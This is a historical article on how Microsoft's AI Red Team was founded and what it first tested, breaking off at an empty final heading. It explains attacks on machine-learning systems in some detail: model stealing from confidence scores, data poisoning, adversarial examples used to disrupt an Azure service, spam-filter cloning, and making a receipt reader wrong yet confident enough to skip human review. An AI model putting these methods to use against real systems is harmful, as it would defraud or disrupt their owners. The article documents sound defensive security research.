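# The founding of the Microsoft AI Red Team in 2018 and its early mandate

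## What security problem was the team set up to address?

The Microsoft AI Red Team is a group of security specialists who attack Microsoft's own AI systems to find their weaknesses before outsiders do. In a September 2025 post, Microsoft dated the team to 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The AI in Microsoft's products was then mostly classical machine learning, meaning classifiers and prediction models for tasks such as filtering spam and flagging malware. Testing these models as an attacker would required knowledge from two fields that had little contact with each other. Red teaming was practiced in network and cloud security, while adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine learning systems, was pursued mostly at universities.

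### Red teaming and "assume breach"

A red team plays the attacker against its own organization's systems to find weaknesses. The idea came from the military. Governments used it long before companies did, according to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, a report on a talk by John Walton, a security manager for Office 365. In a typical exercise, the red team attacks part of the organization's systems while a blue team tries to detect and stop the attack.

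Microsoft had run red-team exercises on its cloud for years before it told most customers about them on November 11, 2014, in a white paper and a short post, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014). The company wrote that its red team simulated real breaches of its Azure cloud platform and Office 365 to test how well staff detected and responded to intrusions. Microsoft called this approach "assume breach". Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* explains that decades of work on keeping intruders out remain worthwhile but will sometimes fail, so defenders should act as though someone is already inside or about to be.

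According to Microsoft's customer documentation, Azure and Microsoft 365 each employ separate full-time red and blue teams, and the red teams use real adversaries' methods against the live production systems. *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) adds that the company used the results of these exercises to decide where to spend money and effort on defense. When the AI red team was new, Microsoft (2019) still described its whole cloud as operating under this posture.

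All of this assumes that an attack is a break-in, in which someone gets past a control, moves around where they have no right to be, and leaves traces that a good blue team can find. Attacks on machine learning often have none of these features.

### How to attack a model

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's product teams, points out that an attacker can also get harmless mail sent to the spam folder.

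In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Marshall and colleagues describe someone submitting a legitimate antivirus program as a malware sample. If the detection service trains its next model on that submission, the service may remove the antivirus program from customers' machines.

In model stealing, the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to train a working copy. If a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, returns its exact confidence *p* with every answer, the attacker can calculate log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, so for a model with *n* features, *n* + 1 suitable queries recover all of them. Marshall and colleagues therefore advise engineers to return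 rounded confidence values, which are precise enough for most honest users.

Attackers can combine these methods. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the engineer later known as the AI red team's founder, described the common sequence on a Microsoft podcast, *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021). Attackers query the real model until they have enough data to build a replica, work out offline which inputs fool the replica, and then send those inputs to the real model. The method works because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. It is hard for a blue team to detect because the early queries can look like ordinary use, and most of the trial and error takes place on the attacker's own computer, where Microsoft's sensors can't record it.

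Academics had studied these problems for well over a decade by then. Siva Kumar traced the field to 2004 and named Daniel Lowd as one of its early figures. In 2005 Lowd published his early papers on defeating spam filters and other classifiers with Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research. Interest surged after a 2014 paper that Siva Kumar called "seminal" but did not name. The description best fits work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. In January 2021 Siva Kumar estimated that about 2,000 papers had appeared in the previous five or six years. He gave that figure in speech and has a professional interest in the subject, so it is probably good only as an order of magnitude.

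In another episode of the podcast, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020), Andrew Marshall, the guide's lead author, said that much of the research on these attacks consisted of contrived demonstrations that needed "a bunch of leaps to justify", and that the industry was only beginning to see real exploitation. His main example was a customer who trained a model on price feeds from several trading firms ("let's just say it was oil") and used it to decide where to drill and which way to bet on futures. Someone compromised one of the data providers and contaminated its feed. The customer received the bad data over a secure connection, the model learned from it day after day, and the decisions went wrong.

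Marshall named no customer or date in this anecdote. It is also slightly ambiguous, because he did not know whether the attacker was targeting the customer's model. The attacker had broken into the provider through ordinary security holes. The anecdote still shows that encrypting a connection does not help here, because encryption protects data on its way from the provider and this data was wrong before it left.

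### Tay

Microsoft's best-known AI failure was Tay, a Twitter chatbot it released on March 23, 2016, two years before the date Microsoft gives for the team's founding. Tay was meant to get better at conversation by talking to people. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) explained that week that Tay picked up the language of the tweets users sent it. Microsoft apparently had not expected users to feed it abuse on purpose.

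They did so within hours. *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas case study from Ethics Unwrapped, recounts how one user tweeted that Jews had "probably" carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the same claim as fact. Tay also had a "repeat after me" function, which let anyone dictate its tweets. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets but could not keep up, and took the bot offline in less than 16 hours. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

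Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, published an apology, which Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes at length. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." He blamed the outcome on a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability, which is how one would describe a security incident. But the testing he described sounds more like product testing, focused on whether people would enjoy the conversation, than the work of a red team, which would have started from users who wanted to ruin it.

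Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, a post from January 2023, presents Tay as an early example of data poisoning. The label fits only part of what happened. When Tay picked up phrases from users and reused them in later conversations, users were in effect tampering with its training data. But users could also make Tay repeat a sentence on command without changing the model, and there the fault lay in a feature that worked as designed.

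Tay's influence is clearer in the security guidance Microsoft wrote afterwards than in the founding of the red team. *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 trade press report in Dark Reading, comes close to linking Tay to the team when it says the attack had demonstrated to Microsoft that machine learning would bring threats. But this is a reporter's interpretation four years after the event, and it does not establish that Tay led anyone to set up a team.

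### What existing practice missed

Microsoft already had a process for catching security flaws before release, called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). First published in 2004, it requires certain security steps in designing, building and releasing software. One step is threat modeling, in which engineers map how data moves through a system, mark where it passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and ask what an attacker could do there.

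Extending this to machine learning was hard. Marshall, whose team owned the SDL, told Microsoft's podcast that the team tried not to introduce a requirement unless there was an automated tool ready for engineers to run. For attacks on models, there was hardly anything to automate. Detection was "very primitive" where it existed, and a team that found a problem would probably have to design a fix for its own service.

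People who knew both security and data science were also scarce. Marshall's colleague Ann Johnson called them "platinum unicorns". The abstract of a talk by Marshall, Parikh and Rojas, in *AI Security Engineering*, describes a security engineer who does not know how to protect a service against these attacks, a data scientist who does not know how to detect them, and a person on call who does not know how serious they are. Siva Kumar told Microsoft's podcast that when he and his colleagues surveyed 28 other organizations, from small businesses to governments, they heard that the tools and processes did not exist.

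Much of Microsoft's early thinking on this came through Aether, its internal body on AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research, which had a workstream for security engineering. Microsoft first stated the problem publicly in a paper, "Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft", which it prepared with its AI and Research group and announced in February 2019. According to Microsoft's summary of the findings in the announcement, models are largely unable to tell malicious input from harmless but unusual data. Many train on uncurated public datasets that are open to contributions, so attackers can add data without breaking in. If they contribute enough in the right format, over time "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data". Microsoft also wanted AI systems to keep forensic records so that engineers could establish when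 a model made a decision, which data had influenced it and whether that data could be trusted.

The paper is older than its announcement. According to Microsoft's own post, the company's book on AI and society, *The Future Computed* (2018), published early that year, already refers to it. In January 2020, the threat modeling specialist Adam Shostack called it "last December's" paper in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He must have meant December 2018, because he also described documents from November 2019 as building on it. So a public version existed by the end of 2018, and some version probably existed at the start of that year. (The July 2024 date on the download page of Microsoft (2024) can only mark a later upload.) Microsoft was therefore describing the problem at about the time it says it formed the team, and possibly before.

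In November 2019, Aether's working group on engineering practices issued practical instructions in the threat modeling guide, which Siva Kumar wrote with three others. The guide supplements the SDL, mainly by adding training data and the systems that store it to the threat model. Marshall and colleagues tell engineers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider, which applies the "assume breach" approach from network security to datasets. They also supply questions for the security review about how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data, whether it trains on input from users, and whether it can roll back to an earlier version of the model and retrain.

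The guide describes eleven threats, most with countermeasures and a severity rating, and matches each to a problem security engineers would recognize. For instance, it compares targeted poisoning to an intruder's persistence on a compromised machine. A companion document by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) extends the SDL "bug bar" to machine learning. The bug bar is the scale Microsoft uses to decide how urgently to deal with a flaw.

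Tay's influence is easiest to see in the questions on harm to customers, although the guide never names the bot. Shostack found these questions "very Tay-focused" and counted three out of eight that concerned trolling or bad publicity. He also complained that there was very little on bias, and that the heavy use of review questions suggested threat modeling was something a security adviser did shortly before launch.

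Shostack also doubted that some of the attacks were as new as they looked. In one scenario from a companion taxonomy, an attacker supposedly needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it. Shostack replied that the attacker would still need privileged access to get the altered image back into the hospital's records. Marshall and colleagues concede in their guide that breaking the ordinary software underneath a model was still easier than attacking the model. The case for specialists in AI attacks was that existing reviews and defenses were poorly equipped to detect these attacks, even though they were not the easiest way in.

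Neither the February 2019 announcement nor the November 2019 guide mentions a dedicated AI red team, and neither do the five engineering challenges that Shostack listed from the paper. This is weak evidence about whether the team existed, because the guide was for product teams preparing for a design review, who had no particular need to know who else at Microsoft was attacking models. But a design review depends on what engineers believe about their own system. They can answer every question about poisoned data in good faith and still be wrong, and the guide doesn't provide for anyone to check their answers by attacking the finished model.

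## Who founded the team, when, and where did it sit in Microsoft?

Microsoft credits Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, one of the guide's four writers, with founding the AI red team. He spent his first years at the company building software to catch intruders. Microsoft's later account of the team's beginnings can be checked against several of his surviving talks and papers from 2018 and early 2019.

### The data cowboy

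Siva Kumar joined Microsoft in 2013 from Carnegie Mellon University. He told Microsoft's podcast in January 2021 that the company had no position for machine learning engineers when he joined, so his boss let him pick his own title. He chose "data cowboy", after Woody in *Toy Story*, and still signed articles with it in 2025.

Siva Kumar worked in Azure Security Data Science, a group that used machine learning to spot attacks on Microsoft's cloud and its customers. He managed about 18 engineers when Bloomberg profiled him in January 2019, in a story that Fortune ran as *Microsoft, Google Use Artificial Intelligence to Fight Hackers* (2019). Algorithms like theirs had recently caught a hacker trying to log in from Romania with the account of a retailer's administrator, who usually logged on from New York. Siva Kumar was among those called when an alarm went off. One night the intruders turned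 out to be Microsoft's own red team, who bought him a cake to make up for the lost sleep.

That was the conventional red team, and the article mentions no other. It discusses attacks on machine learning near the beginning and end, but as threats that so far "feature more in research papers than real life". The reporter was writing about AI as a defense, so the omission is only weak evidence that Microsoft had no AI red team at the time.

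Siva Kumar was already speaking in public about such attacks. He gave a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, apparently in August 2018, which TIB has archived as *Towards a framework to quantitatively assess AI safety*. Engineers and regulators inspect a bridge before opening it to traffic, and he asked what the equivalent inspection would be for a machine learning system. His biography for the talk lists his primary focus as searching security logs for malicious activity. BSidesLV's *Ram Shankar*, a speaker profile from the same year, describes him as a "security data wrangler" with patents in intrusion detection.

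Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues asked in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (October 2018) which attacks from the research literature American law would reach. In one scenario, an attacker poisons a medical dataset so that dosages change by 359 percent for a tenth of the patients. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, plausibly covers this, because the attacker has sent something that damages a computer system. The authors were less sure about a system that learns from its users, like Tay, because it is hard to say when a harmless message becomes a malicious one or when the model counts as damaged. They thought copyright would do little against model stealing, since it protects a program's code and a stolen model can do the same job with different code.

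The paper ends by advising researchers, among other things, to build systems that keep the evidence an investigator would need after an attack. Microsoft asked for much the same in the paper it announced the following February. None of this is red teaming, but the acknowledgments hint at what Siva Kumar was doing at the time. He thanks his colleagues in Azure Security Data Science "for holding the fort during his time away". The most likely place he went is Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of his co-authors worked and where he was an affiliate by the next spring. He also thanks several security experts, including John Walton, presumably the Office 365 security manager who lectured on Microsoft's wargames. Siva Kumar was therefore at least talking to people who knew conventional red teaming well.

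By March 2019 Siva Kumar had turned his DEF CON questions into a framework with recommended practices, which he presented at a data conference in San Francisco. The announcement (O'Reilly, 2019) credits the work to Azure Security Data Science, Microsoft Research and the Berkman Klein Center. The accompanying profile, *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* (O'Reilly, 2019), still describes his team as modeling security logs.

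This omission is harder to dismiss than Bloomberg's, because a speaker advertising a talk on protecting models from attackers would have had good reason to mention that he ran a red team. But he may have been told not to discuss it, just as Microsoft long kept quiet about its cloud red team.

### 2018 or 2019

Siva Kumar founded the Microsoft AI Red Team in 2018, according to his April 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. He formed it by bringing together cybersecurity experts, as the company did for its other products, according to a July 2024 Microsoft feature, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024). Microsoft wrote in August 2023 that it had established the team "as AI systems became more prevalent". The team's own paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), says that the team grew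 out of existing red teaming at Microsoft and was "officially established in 2018".

All of these statements come from Microsoft or its employees, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None gives a month, names another founding member or describes an operation from 2018. The section on operations in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper starts in 2021, so its figures can't confirm the founding date. There may have been earlier operations that the paper leaves out because it is about generative AI.

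Ray's chronology is also imprecise. She writes that another group at Microsoft was studying the harms of generative technology "at the same time" as Siva Kumar formed the team, and that the two groups "quickly" joined forces. That is hard to reconcile with a founding in 2018, when Microsoft's products still relied mostly on classical machine learning. She seems to have combined events from several years.

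The evidence for 2019 comes from journalists who had interviewed Siva Kumar. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams*, from June 2022, dates the AI red teams of "Big Tech companies like Microsoft, Meta, and Google" to the period since 2019. That description is too broad to establish when Microsoft's team began, although it predates Microsoft's August 2023 post by more than a year. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) specifically dates Siva Kumar's launch of the team to 2019 and repeats the year when describing the team's original focus. Siva Kumar also mentioned that year in the interview, telling the reporter that if they had spoken in 2019, he would have described his job as imitating hackers who work for governments.

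Further evidence for 2019 comes from ABES, a Brazilian trade association, which carries an English version of Ray's feature. It follows the original almost sentence by sentence but says Siva Kumar formed the team in 2019. The phrasing suggests that someone translated the piece into Portuguese and back, and a translator could have mistyped the year. But the description of Siva Kumar's job is also different, which suggests that an editor changed the text, and Microsoft may have circulated two versions. The page is undated, so it is unclear which year was the correction.

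### "I was the red team"

The most useful testimony dates from June 2021, before Microsoft was telling the founding story in its blog posts. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of Microsoft's security podcast Security Unlocked, Hyrum Anderson described his job as principal architect of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. Anderson, an engineer, had worked at national laboratories and at the security company Mandiant before becoming chief scientist of another security firm, Endgame. He was known for showing how an attacker could get past malware detectors built on machine learning.

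Anderson said he had joined Microsoft "about a year and a half ago", which puts his arrival around the end of 2019. Siva Kumar had recruited him to what Anderson called "a startup inside Microsoft", and the two led it together. Anderson also said Siva Kumar had championed the effort internally for several years before that, which dates it to 2018 or earlier. But Anderson recalled Siva Kumar telling him about "the cool efforts he wanted to get started here", which sounds more like a plan than a working team.

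He said the red team's work had become much more sophisticated since he started, when "I was the red team". For the first engagement, he accompanied the conventional Azure red team as its machine learning specialist.

Will Pearce joined next. In Security Unlocked's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, also from June 2021, he introduced himself as the group's AI red team lead and said he had been at Microsoft for "nine months-ish", so he probably arrived in the autumn of 2020. Unlike Anderson, he had spent his career breaking into networks and had no formal background in data science.

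But Pearce had stolen a model before he joined. He and at least one colleague noticed that a spam filter exposed its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They sent it the entire Enron collection, a large public archive of the bankrupt company's email, and recorded the score for every message. They then trained a copy of the filter on the results and used it to find which words the original scored as good or bad.

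Until Pearce joined, Anderson needed the Azure red team to find a way to the model before he could attack it. Pearce could do both and run a whole operation himself. In Anderson's words, he "gets both sides of the coin." Pearce also built Counterfit, the team's attack tool. The team was still small. In January 2021, when Siva Kumar described who attacked Microsoft's models, he named only Pearce and Anderson. By June, Pearce also mentioned a couple of experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers.

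An effort may have begun in 2018 and gained dedicated staff later, which would reconcile most of the evidence. Siva Kumar was lecturing and publishing on attacks against models in 2018 while his official work was still intrusion detection. The first person known to have attacked models for the team arrived around the end of 2019, and the first known to have led its red team came the following autumn.

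Two of Microsoft's statements are harder to reconcile with Anderson's account. "Officially established" suggests a formal decision in 2018, and Ray says Siva Kumar gathered experts that year. If he did, it is unclear where they had gone by the time Anderson arrived. They may have been people from other security teams who helped when asked. Anderson may also have been exaggerating, since he was speaking off the cuff and is modest about his security skills throughout the episode, but he had no obvious motive for making the team he co-led sound smaller than it had been.

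So either Microsoft approved a team in 2018 and took more than a year to staff it, or it later counted from when Siva Kumar began arguing for one. The second possibility better explains why articles based on interviews with him often give 2019. Either way, 2018 is a reasonable date for the start of the effort, but there is no good evidence that a group was attacking Microsoft's models that year.

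### Founder and co-lead

The Berkman Klein Center's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* credits Siva Kumar with founding the team, but Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*, a profile from Anderson's later employer, states that Anderson "founded Microsoft's AI Red Team" and chaired its governing board. Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* says he organized the team and oversaw "the first exercises on production AI systems".

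The two men do not appear to disagree about this. They wrote a book together on attacks against machine learning, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*. Robust Intelligence, the company Anderson joined after Microsoft, has a page about the book with joint biographies, which say that Siva Kumar "founded" the team and Anderson "led" it. The host of Afternoon Cyber Tea (2023), another Microsoft podcast, introduced Siva Kumar as the founder in an episode where Anderson was also a guest.

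Anderson's 2021 account is the strongest evidence, because he was describing a current colleague, not summarizing his own career. He said that Siva Kumar "has led this effort" and that he himself had come to help. On that evidence, Siva Kumar has the better claim to be called the founder. Cisco's wording is understandable, though, because Anderson was the first to do the attacking.

### Facebook and the claim to be first

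In his 2025 column, Siva Kumar called the team "the industry's first red team focused on AI". Three months earlier, Microsoft had made the weaker claim that it was one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI, the company's term for concerns such as fairness and harmful content.

The obvious rival is Facebook. Siva Kumar knew of its team by June 2020, when *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cited an IEEE Spectrum article that mentioned "Facebook's AI Red Team". The article covered the December 2019 launch of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognizes faked videos. Facebook was therefore publicly using this name for a team at about the time Anderson was arriving at Microsoft. By November 2020, Microsoft employees were discussing their own red teaming of machine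 learning on the company's podcast.

If Microsoft's team began in 2018, it probably came first. If it began in 2019, the order is unclear without knowing the months. Facebook may well have been the first to employ someone to attack models.

The two teams also had at least partly different jobs. According to the passage that Siva Kumar and his co-authors quote, Facebook's team analyzed "the threats that AI poses to the social media giant". That would include a deepfake uploaded by an outsider, which can do harm without anyone attacking a Facebook model. Google's ProFair program differed more from Microsoft's team. Tech Brew counted it among the AI red teams in 2022, but it tested products for fairness, for instance by checking whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones. It belonged to Google's central Responsible Innovation team, whereas Microsoft's team had developed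 inside a security organization.

### The team's place in Microsoft

It is not entirely clear when the work left Azure Security Data Science, Siva Kumar's original group. In November 2020 Sharon Xia, who managed the group's program managers and was one of the colleagues Siva Kumar had thanked in 2018, said in Security Unlocked's *Protecting Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that the group had 30 data scientists and that its duties included protecting machine learning models. She also said that a red team was actively attacking machine learning systems, but not whose it was. Two months later the podcast's host introduced Siva Kumar as a member of Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning. The new group may have split off from the old one or worked alongside it.

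Anderson told Security Unlocked that one half of Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning was a red team that attacked models, while the other half turned the lessons into defensive tools for Microsoft and its partners. The team also worked with Andrew Marshall and his colleagues in Aether, who conducted risk assessments and spread defensive guidance through the company. Microsoft could therefore use results from real attacks in its advice to engineers.

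By June 2022 the team answered to an AI Red Team Board of executives from different parts of Microsoft, Siva Kumar told Tech Brew. Anderson's biographies say he chaired the board when the team ran its first exercises on production systems. If so, the board is older than that article. Such a board would have been useful to a small security group that wanted to attack other departments' products, since its executives could presumably settle objections. The criteria for choosing targets are unknown. Microsoft declined to give them to Tech Brew or to say what share of its AI projects went to the red team.

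Siva Kumar was still in Azure Security in 2022, according to a conference biography, USENIX's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*. Early the next year, Microsoft announced research by "a dedicated AI Security Red Team within Microsoft Threat Intelligence", the organization that tracks hackers for the whole company. The announcement lists Siva Kumar and eight other contributors, but not Anderson or Pearce. This looks like a move from a unit for one product line to one that served all of Microsoft, but the unit names were not consistent. In April 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) listed Siva Kumar under Microsoft Security Research. That affiliation may have been out of date, since the report came out of a workshop held in July 2022.

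The team later added specialists from fields other than security as its scope widened after GPT-4. In June 2026 it was still a separate organization from the conventional red team, according to CSO Online, but the two were working together more because of the spread of AI agents. Agents can search databases and issue refunds as well as produce text, so they combine the weaknesses of ordinary software with those of models. Pete Bryan, the AI red team's technical lead, thinks agents are forcing the two kinds of red team to converge.

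## What did the team test first, and what did it find?

The best-documented early exercise was an attack on an internal Azure service that used machine learning to assign hardware to requests for computing power. Microsoft has never named the service or published a full report. The known details come from a short case study, a conference talk and later interviews. These accounts differ on who carried out the exercise and whether it was run against the live service.

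### The Azure exercise

The conventional Azure red team carried out the break-in. Hyrum Anderson, the machine learning specialist on the exercise, told Security Unlocked in June 2021 that he explained to his colleagues what a model would look like if they came across one. He credited "Kathy and Susie" with finding the models. They were probably Kathy Vu and Suzy Shapperle, who are listed with Anderson as Microsoft contributors to *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the 2020 catalogue of attacks that included the case study. Anderson then worked out how to break the models, and his colleagues completed the operation.

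According to the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, the aim was to disrupt the service. The team first gathered information about the model. It logged in with a valid account, rather than exploiting a software flaw, and found the trained model's file and the training data it needed. It then searched offline for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give the wrong answer. Finally, it sent these to the service through an exposed API, the interface that other programs use to make requests.

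Microsoft gave more details in 2023, when it began to publicize the AI red team. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers with other customers' machines. The team could craft requests that exploited the machine learning component to get virtual machines created in places that suited an attacker. Heavy activity on those machines could then slow down other customers on the same hardware, a problem known as a "noisy neighbor", so an attacker could disrupt their service without breaking into their machines. Microsoft has not disclosed which parts of a request the model relied on, or how much the team had to change them.

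The case study, this story and a talk Anderson gave at the USENIX Enigma conference in February 2021 very likely all describe the same exercise. This is an inference, because the case study doesn't mention hardware or virtual machines, but the talk links the two accounts. SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of press coverage of the talk, describes the target as an automated system that assigned hardware in response to cloud requests. It says the team found adversarial examples that could lead to a denial of service, which locks out legitimate users. Anderson also told Security Unlocked that parts of his first engagement were already public.

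In the talk, Anderson advised data science teams to run sanity checks to keep a model from assigning more resources than it should. He also warned that internal models are not safe just because outsiders can't reach them directly. In his abstract for the talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), he concluded that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine learning systems.

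The Azure exercise supports his point. Without the account's access to the model file and training data, the team would have had to attack the model from outside with much less information. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) similarly warns that too much reliance on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice."

### Did the team attack the live service?

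According to the 2023 account, the team built and attacked an offline version of the system to avoid the risk of affecting real customers. SoS-VO also mentions tests only on a recreated system. But according to the original case study, the team followed its offline work with an online attack, and replaying the adversarial examples through the API helped disrupt the service.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, describes the operation more explicitly in *ATLAS* (2020), the current version of the catalogue. It divides the operation into eight steps. In one, the team submits its examples to the API to check that they work "on the production system". In the last, it replays them and achieves its goals.

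The accounts could both be true if the team confirmed on the live service that its examples fooled the model, but caused the overload only on its own copy. That would have been sensible, since a few wrong answers would do little harm and an outage could do a lot. This is still a guess, and the original wording suggests that the online attack contributed to actual disruption. MITRE cites no source for its statement about the production system. The surviving copy of the original page is also undated, so someone may have edited it after October 23, 2020, when MITRE says the entry was created.

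The credit for the exercise changed too. The original page names two groups, the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team. By March 2023, AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credited only "the Microsoft AI Red Team", as MITRE now does. This isn't exactly wrong, because Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning housed the AI red team. But it is less accurate than the original credit because it leaves out the Azure Red Team, which, by Anderson's account, broke in, found the models and completed the attack.

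MITRE dates the exercise to 2020 without giving a month. That fits Anderson's arrival around the end of 2019. It also fits Siva Kumar's recollection, on Afternoon Cyber Tea in October 2023, that in 2019 he was still putting the AI red team together and "shopping around this idea to people".

### Altered images on an edge product

The Azure exercise may not have been the first. MITRE dates another test to February 2020, when the Azure red team attacked a new Microsoft product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on or near the device that collects the data. The original case study and MITRE's later version credit only the Azure red team. Anderson had probably joined Microsoft by then and may have helped, but neither version mentions his group.

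This test required much less conventional hacking. After some research on the target, the team obtained a publicly available version of the model, sent it queries and studied the answers. It then built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways too small for a person to notice, until the model misclassified it. The actual product also misclassified the altered image.

The case study shows that when a product is built on a public model, an attacker can practice on that model first. Keeping the product's own model secret then offers limited protection, because the public model's mistakes may carry over to it. The case study does not record what the image showed, what the product mistook it for or how many attempts the team needed.

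### Querying, copying and attacking

In both exercises, the team could experiment offline, using a stolen model in one and a public model related to the target in the other. An attacker who has neither can follow the sequence Siva Kumar described, building a replica from the target's answers and practicing on it.

Will Pearce, who joined as red team lead later in 2020, and Severi called copying a model "the most fundamental attack primitive" in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of conference slides from 2021, and recommended it "all the time". The attacker needs only an initial dataset and a way to submit inputs and see the outputs. A label alone, such as "cat", is enough to begin, but a confidence score helps, and scores for several possible labels help more.

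The clearest example is Pearce's earlier copy of a spam filter. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the filter was Proofpoint's and Pearce worked with Nick Landers. They found emails that fooled the copy and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favorably.

The method also worked for people unconnected to the team. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model to imitate commercial translation services, including Microsoft's Bing Translator. Inputs that caused errors in this model also made the Google and Systran websites swap chosen words, drop sentences and produce vulgar translations.

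Microsoft wrote in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that it had found model stealing was "not the end goal" but a step toward evasion. It attributed this finding to its "vast experience", which is hard to reconcile with how few people were then attacking models for the team. But the published cases support the finding, since Pearce and the Berkeley researchers each used a copied model to attack the original.

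An input that fools the copy may still fail on the original. Pearce and Severi warned, for example, that saving an altered image as a JPG can ruin the attack, because compression removes or distorts the small changes that made it work.

### Receipts, offensive text and a partner's system

Pearce described a test of expense fraud to Security Unlocked in June 2021. Someone spends $20, changes the 2 on the receipt to a 3, submits it and makes $10. Many systems that read receipts send them to a person if the model's confidence is below 90 percent and otherwise accept the model's reading. The attacker therefore has to make the model both wrong and confident, for example by getting it to read $30 with 95 percent confidence, so that nobody looks at the receipt.

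Such a rule protects much better against honest uncertainty, like a blurred photograph, than against someone trying to raise the score. Pearce didn't name the expense system or say whether the altered digit would have looked like a 3 to a person. The digit's appearance matters because a human reviewer could catch a change that fooled only the model, but might miss a good ordinary forgery.

The team also tested several language models and got them to produce racist or impolite text. Pearce mentioned this briefly, without naming the models or giving a success rate. He was more concerned about privacy. Language models can memorize parts of their training data, so anyone who can query a model may be able to extract personal information from it. He pointed out that companies know which compliance rules apply to a database of personal information, but data scientists often don't apply those rules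 to a model that contains the same information.

Tech Brew reported in June 2022 that Amanda Minnich, another member of the red team, attacked a machine learning system operated by a Microsoft partner. She started with only one block of code. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several, and finally succeeded by replaying a sequence of images in a continuous loop.

Tech Brew wrote that Minnich then had "control over the AI system", but did not explain what the system did or what she could make it do. Feeding a system false images does not necessarily give an attacker control over it. The attack was also simple, since replaying a recording requires no mathematics. A defender could try to block it by checking that the images are live, without changing the model.

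### Counterfit

Counterfit, the team's attack tool, began as a collection of scripts that Pearce wrote for his own use. When he arrived at Microsoft, researchers had already published code for many attacks, but most of it came in programming libraries that handled only one or two types of data. Pearce had to test models that worked with text, images, audio and tables of numbers. Writing a new script for every attack took too long, and he did not want to use "five different tools".

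Pearce therefore built Counterfit, a single command-line program that ran the existing libraries, mainly the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. The user tells Counterfit how to send inputs to a model and read the answers, then chooses an attack. Counterfit repeatedly changes the input and checks the result until the attack succeeds or runs out of attempts. Pearce modeled the interface on conventional hacking tools so that security staff could use it without knowing the mathematics behind the attacks.

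Microsoft listed three uses for it when it released the tool to the public:

- Red teams could use its ready-made attacks against a particular model and connect it to their other hacking tools.
- Security staff could scan many models for known weaknesses, then repeat the scan after making fixes to see whether the results had improved.
- Data scientists and engineers could study its logs, which recorded the attacks, to understand how a model failed.

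Pearce hoped the logs would also help organizations learn to detect attacks, since many machine learning systems kept no security records. But Counterfit itself did not protect anything, and when the podcast's host asked how it would help stop someone from stealing a model, Pearce laughed and replied, "it doesn't." He also had no good answer for how to keep criminals from using it. He expected attackers to develop these techniques anyway and hoped a public tool would push organizations to prepare. He conceded, though, that attacks on machine learning were "not really on the radar of attackers" yet.

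The name is a pun on "counterfeit", meaning a stolen copy of a model, and "fitting", the usual term for training one. The first public version may not have included ready-made attacks for stealing models. Microsoft said that it did when announcing the release, but seven months later it described that version as providing evasion attacks and listed model extraction, another name for stealing, among the additions in a new version. The update also added attacks that try to reconstruct training data or determine whether a particular record was in it.

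Microsoft's August 2023 post about the AI red team dates Counterfit to 2020, which is wrong if it means the public release. Microsoft announced Counterfit on May 3, 2021, as a notice in its forum confirms (JasonCohen1892's *New Blog Post* (2021)). Pearce probably joined only in autumn 2020, so at most he could have started writing the scripts that year.

### What came of the tests

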